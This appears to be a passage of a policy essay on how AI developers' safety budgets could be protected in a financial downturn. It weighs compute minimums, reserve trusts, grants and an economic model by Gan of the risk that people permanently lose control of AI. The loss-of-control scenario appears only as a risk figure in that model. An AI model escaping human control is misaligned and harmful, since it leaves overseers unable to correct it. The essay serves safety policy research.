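Ten episodes are too few to separate the effect of money from the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose four things matter: whether a company is rich, whether its leaders care about safety, whether a rival is close behind, and whether regulators are watching. Even if each has only two possible values, there are 16 combinations, so ten different episodes would leave at least six without an example. Three of the ten also come from OpenAI within about two months, under the same chief executive and during the same public alarm, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

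Another problem is that these episodes all made the news. Suppose there are 20 rich developers and 20 poor ones, and five in each group close a safety team, so wealth makes no difference. If reporters hear about four of the closures at the rich, famous companies but only one at the poor ones, rich companies will seem four times as likely to close a safety team.

The public record of pauses has the opposite bias. Companies have good reason to announce that they have stopped training on safety grounds, but they usually say nothing when they consider a pause and decide against it. The record therefore contains most pauses but few of the occasions when a developer should have paused and did not.

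Meta's two closures come closest to a fair comparison. Under the same chief executive, the company broke up one safety team when its quarterly free cash flow was almost nothing and another in 2023, when it was $13.6 billion. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two decisions, in November 2022, and Meta then joined the race to build generative AI, which gave it a new reason to move staff into products.

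## Can safety spending be protected from a funding downturn?

In the episodes of 2022 to 2026, AI developers mostly had money or could still raise it. A downturn would put more pressure on their safety budgets, because investors could stop funding losses and lenders could raise their rates just as customers cut back.

### Research in a recession

In some ways a recession is a good time for research, because a company with weak sales gives up less by moving engineers from today's products to future ones. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues studied 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004 in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), and found that those without credit constraints invested more in research when business was bad.

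Firms short of credit, by contrast, cut their research spending sharply in recessions and did not raise it in proportion when the economy recovered. For example, a firm that spent 100 on research, cut 30 in a recession and later restored half of the cut would end up spending 85. A second recession with the same percentage cut and partial recovery would leave it spending about 72.

The pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few tangible assets. A lender can seize and sell a factory but can do little with a half-finished research project. OpenAI fits this description well because it loses money and rents much of its compute. Anthropic also rents compute, but its reserves of roughly $250 billion would let it go without credit for years. Alphabet and Microsoft own data centres and have other businesses to borrow against.

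The French figures cover all research, so they do not show whether managers cut safety work more or less than other research. Cyert and March's theory suggests they would cut it more, because its contribution to profit is hard to calculate.

### How trouble would spread

A hyperscaler could in principle keep funding safety while the labs struggled, but Amazon's and Google's own finances depend partly on Anthropic. They invest in it, rent it chips, resell its models and compete with it. After the share offering, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offering price. If the shares fell to half that price, the two companies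 would lose more than $150 billion on paper.

Anthropic also depends on the hyperscalers for sales. Cloud marketplaces, where hyperscalers sell other companies' software to their own customers, supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Trouble at a hyperscaler could therefore hurt Anthropic, just as trouble at Anthropic could hurt a hyperscaler.

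Losing Anthropic as a customer would not ruin Amazon. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, or almost $12 billion a year if spread evenly. That is about 5 percent of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026. The damage would be greater if many AI customers cut back together and left Amazon with data centres that nobody wanted.

Such a fall in demand is plausible because two companies account for most of the orders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the face value of signed compute contracts, including some maximum amounts that the buyers may never spend. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and $250 billion is with Microsoft.

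Anthropic cannot cancel about two thirds of its contracts on this list, though it can leave its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. If OpenAI can cancel easily, a downturn would put less strain on its own budget and more on its suppliers'.

Investors already treat the companies as linked. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. The figures differed because some investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent that day, while Oracle's fell 6 percent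 and Nvidia's 3 percent. Other news could have contributed to these falls.

*OpenAI被困在增长里* (字母AI, 2026), a Chinese analysis of OpenAI's finances, reports that the company's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its own forecast for the quarter. By 6 November, OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is renting. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and Nvidia might have to honour its guarantee, leaving both with less to invest in the next lab that needed money.

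### Would a crash make AI safer?

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, was hopeful about a crash in the essay *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI* (2024), arguing that developers with less money would train fewer large models and have less to spend on lobbying against regulation. A crash could also weaken competitive pressure, which reduced safety work more than any shortage of cash did in the episodes since 2022.

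*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports part of this argument, although it is about regulation rather than crashes. The group expects that cutting the compute available for AI research would lengthen the most dangerous period of development and so increase the total safety work done during it. But it also warns that compute left unused during an international slowdown could make progress very fast once the slowdown ended. The same could happen after a crash if the surviving developers bought idle chips cheaply.

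The gloomier view is that a crash would make struggling developers more desperate. 字母AI describes a vicious circle at OpenAI, in which weak growth makes it harder to raise money, having less money makes it harder to compete, and weaker products slow growth further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly told staff in a December memo that until the company went public its most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which favours work that brings in money soon. Research on dangers that may appear in five years would score badly on that measure. The memo shows how a company short of growth might choose between projects, though it does not show that OpenAI has cut any safety work.

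The effect of a crash on safety depends largely on whether it slows capability research more than safety research. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and spends 3 units of compute a month on safety, or 12 units per model. A crash then slows releases to one every eight months. If the developer cuts safety to 2 units a month, each model gets 16 units, more than before the crash. If it cuts safety to 1 unit a month, each model gets only 8. Safety compute per model rises as long as the developer cuts its monthly safety compute by less than half. Slower releases don't reduce the need for monitoring, because people still use the existing models every day.

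### A fixed share for safety

The simplest way to stop managers from cutting safety first is to fix its share of a budget in advance. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 was an early attempt. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Science*) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount it described as comparable to spending on capabilities.

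This would be a large change for Anthropic. If research accounted for half of its compute costs in the first half of 2026, a third of that research spending would be about $1.5 billion, compared with $0.27 billion at the company's 6 percent. The call also covers salaries, since it applies to budgets and not just to compute.

Bengio and colleagues did not say how anyone would audit the one-third share. They argued that governments should protect whistleblowers and require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Auditors with that access could check budgets too, but they would still have to decide what counts as safety. The paper's list of research problems includes making AI systems behave predictably in new situations, which customers also want. A company already doing enough of this work could meet the target by relabelling it as safety,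 without changing what it spends money on.

The AI Futures Project tries to solve this problem by requiring publication. It suggests that the US government require leading developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Developers would have to publish the results of all work done on the safety compute, and nearly all the code. A company could still use that compute to build better models, but it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would get the results free. It could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to safety charities.

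Embedded auditors, with about as much access as employees, would check how the company used its chips. The group would also rely on harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers. It foresees relabelling through customers too. A friendly company could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and sell that data back to the developer. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

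Researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a company's newest systems, which matter most, if they would have to publish the code. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask the auditors for more. It would also start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Its alternative to publication is to let companies keep their safety research secret while auditors check that the work is real and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

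In a downturn, a minimum share would let the amount shrink along with the budget, unless the rule also limited how much it may fall in one year. The 70 percent minimum for customers would cause a different problem. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, but demand has fallen and customers want only 40. For those 40 units to make up 70 percent of the compute in use, the developer could use no more than

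40 ÷ 0.70 = 57 units

of which safety would get about 14. The other 43 units would have to stand idle, even if safety researchers wanted them, unless the rule let safety work take the place of missing customers.

IFP, an American think tank, instead proposes a rule based on the danger of automated AI research. Once that research passed a threshold of serious risk, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to wider use of AI or to safety work. The rule would protect a developer's safety spending only after the developer crossed the threshold, regardless of its finances.

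### Taking compute from customers or from research

A lab can give safety a larger share of its compute only by taking it from customers or capability research. Gan built an economic model to compare these two options. In the model, one lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The danger during this period is that people permanently lose control of AI.

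Risk builds up with each month with a powerful model and with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk proportionally, so knowledge gained early is worth more. Half of this learning happens without any special compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

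A regulator then looks for the division of compute that gives the lowest risk, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. The value of those services rises with the square root of the customers' share of compute. If that share is constant and research stays at 50 percent, customers must therefore keep at least

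45 × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2 percent

which leaves 14.8 percent for safety, almost three times the original share.

In Gan's main case, a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety lowers this to about 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. Under this schedule, the lab begins with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose less when the compute is spent early, because the models they lose access to are weaker, and the resulting safety knowledge reduces risk for nearly the whole period.

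If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The two results look different, but both come from cutting the total risk accumulated over the period roughly in half. When that total halves, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe becomes its own square root:

√0.25 = 0.50 and √0.75 = 0.87

so a 75 percent risk falls to about 50 percent and a 25 percent risk to about 13.

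Gan took the 75 percent starting risk from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and added 25 percent as a lower case, rather than estimating either from data. He set the power of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is less productive than that, extra compute will achieve less. The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts of what a larger safety budget would do.

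Taking compute from capability research instead would delay the endpoint by 0.11 months, or about three days, for each percentage point moved to safety. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from research reduces risk by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

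The better source of compute for extra safety work depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use after the endpoint. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, the threshold Gan gives, the extra work should draw on customers' share, because a delay would deprive them of a lot of compute. Below that threshold, it should draw on capability research as well.

The threshold also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64 percent, a small cut hardly slows it, so compute for safety should come from research, however much customers could use later. In early 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending did not serve paying customers, which suggests that research is the better source, although the share spent on research alone could be below 64 percent.

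Gan also tested the case where a regulator has to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In his tests, this uncertainty made outcomes only slightly worse, unless safety work also made models more capable. Learning whether it did was more useful than learning whether safety research was unusually weak. This gives auditors a reason to measure the side effects of safety work, as the AI Futures Project suggests in its alternative plan.

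The model contains no money or recessions, and its lab obeys the regulator perfectly, but it still suggests two things about a downturn. First, if customers have stopped wanting more compute, they lose less when capability research slows, so that research should give up more of its chips. Second, safety work done before a downturn keeps its value, because later budget cuts don't erase what researchers have already learned.

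### Money set aside in good years

Nuclear power offers a precedent for protecting money from a company's later troubles. A reactor's owner must dismantle it after it stops earning money, when the owner may be short of cash. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to arrange the money beforehand. They can pay it all at the start, build up a fund over the reactor's life, or obtain a guarantee. A fund must be separate from the owner's other assets and outside the owner's control, so managers cannot borrow from it in a bad year.

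For example, suppose a reactor has 20 years left and will cost $600 million to dismantle at today's prices. The owner pays $25 million a year into a fund that earns 2 percent above inflation, the highest return that the Commission normally lets owners assume. After 20 years the fund holds

25 × (1.02²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.02 = $607 million

If the fund earned nothing above inflation, it would hold $500 million and the owner would have to provide the other $100 million. In 2009, after share prices had collapsed, the Commission asked the owners of 18 nuclear plants how they would deal with the losses in their funds.

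An AI developer could pay into a similar trust, and independent trustees could release the money to its safety teams when revenue or funding fell. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's safety compute costs at most $1.1 billion a year. If salaries and outside testing brought the total to $2 billion, five years of safety work would cost $10 billion, or about 4 percent of Anthropic's reserves after the share sale. For OpenAI, $10 billion would be nearly all the money it had raised in its latest round by early November. Developers can most easily afford a reserve when they least need it, so the best time to require one is soon after a company has raised a lot of money.

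Such a fund could protect salaries most easily. It could also pay for compute, which might be cheaper in a downturn because chips would be less scarce. It would be less able to cover the cost of delaying a model's release. Holding back a new model for a month could cost Anthropic between $0.45 billion and $2.0 billion, so $10 billion would cover between 5 and 22 months of delay and leave nothing for the safety staff.

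Dismantling a reactor has a clear end point and an estimated cost, whereas nobody can say when a developer has done enough safety research. Trustees would have to decide what qualifies, which brings back the problem of relabelling. A company could also cut its ordinary safety budget by whatever the trust paid out. If it normally spent $2 billion and the trust added $0.5 billion, it could lower its own contribution to $1.5 billion, leaving total safety spending unchanged. The trust could prevent this by paying only if the company had spent an agreed minimum of its own money on safety. It should also avoid holding shares in AI companies, which would lose value just as the safety teams needed the money.

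### Money from governments and foundations

Outside funders can keep safety research going when a developer cuts its own. Besides ordinary grants, Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something not yet developed. For instance, a government could promise to buy a reliable test for deception in AI models. Researchers would then have a reason to work on one even if no developer had money to spend.

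Government grants have so far been small compared with the developers' budgets. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, began with £15 million, less than a tenth of the lower estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute in half a year. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the project's backers, so its money was not fully independent of the industry. Grants can pay for salaries and some compute at universities and charities, but researchers there cannot easily replace a developer's own testers, who work with models that outsiders have never seen.

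A foundation is a reliable source of money only if its own wealth is secure. The FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised well over $100 million in grants in 2022, some of it for AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants. Anthropic's employees may give generously to safety charities, but much of their wealth is in Anthropic's shares.

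The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the same weakness on a much larger scale. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, without saying how much would go to research on controlling advanced models. Selling half a percent of its stake each year would have raised $650 million at that price, enough for a large programme of grants. But if OpenAI's value halved, the same sale would raise half as much, and the foundation could have trouble finding buyers for shares in a struggling private company.

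The foundation could do more for safety through its power over OpenAI than through its grants. It appoints OpenAI's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model, so it could insist on a delay too expensive for any grant to cover. But when the new structure began, the boards of the foundation and the company had mostly the same members, so the foundation may be slow to overrule managers who are trying to keep the company in business.

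### Protecting time as well as money

| Protection | Salaries | Compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research budgets (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum compute shares (AI Futures Project) | No | Yes | Partly, by slowing all leading US developers |
| Safety compute taken from customers (Gan) | No | Yes | No |
| Reserve fund held in trust | Yes | Yes, if chips are for sale | For a few months |
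| Government grants | Yes, mostly outside the developers | Some | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, while its shares hold their value | Yes, on the same condition | Could order one at OpenAI |

The loss a developer suffers from delay is the hardest to insure against, but a rule that slowed every developer at once would prevent much of the loss without anyone having to pay. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could keep such a rule in place for a limited time without losing its lead, even if China did not join. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, since much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. Under such a rule, a developer that had lost its investors could spend part of that year testing its next model, knowing that its American rivals had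 to wait as well.
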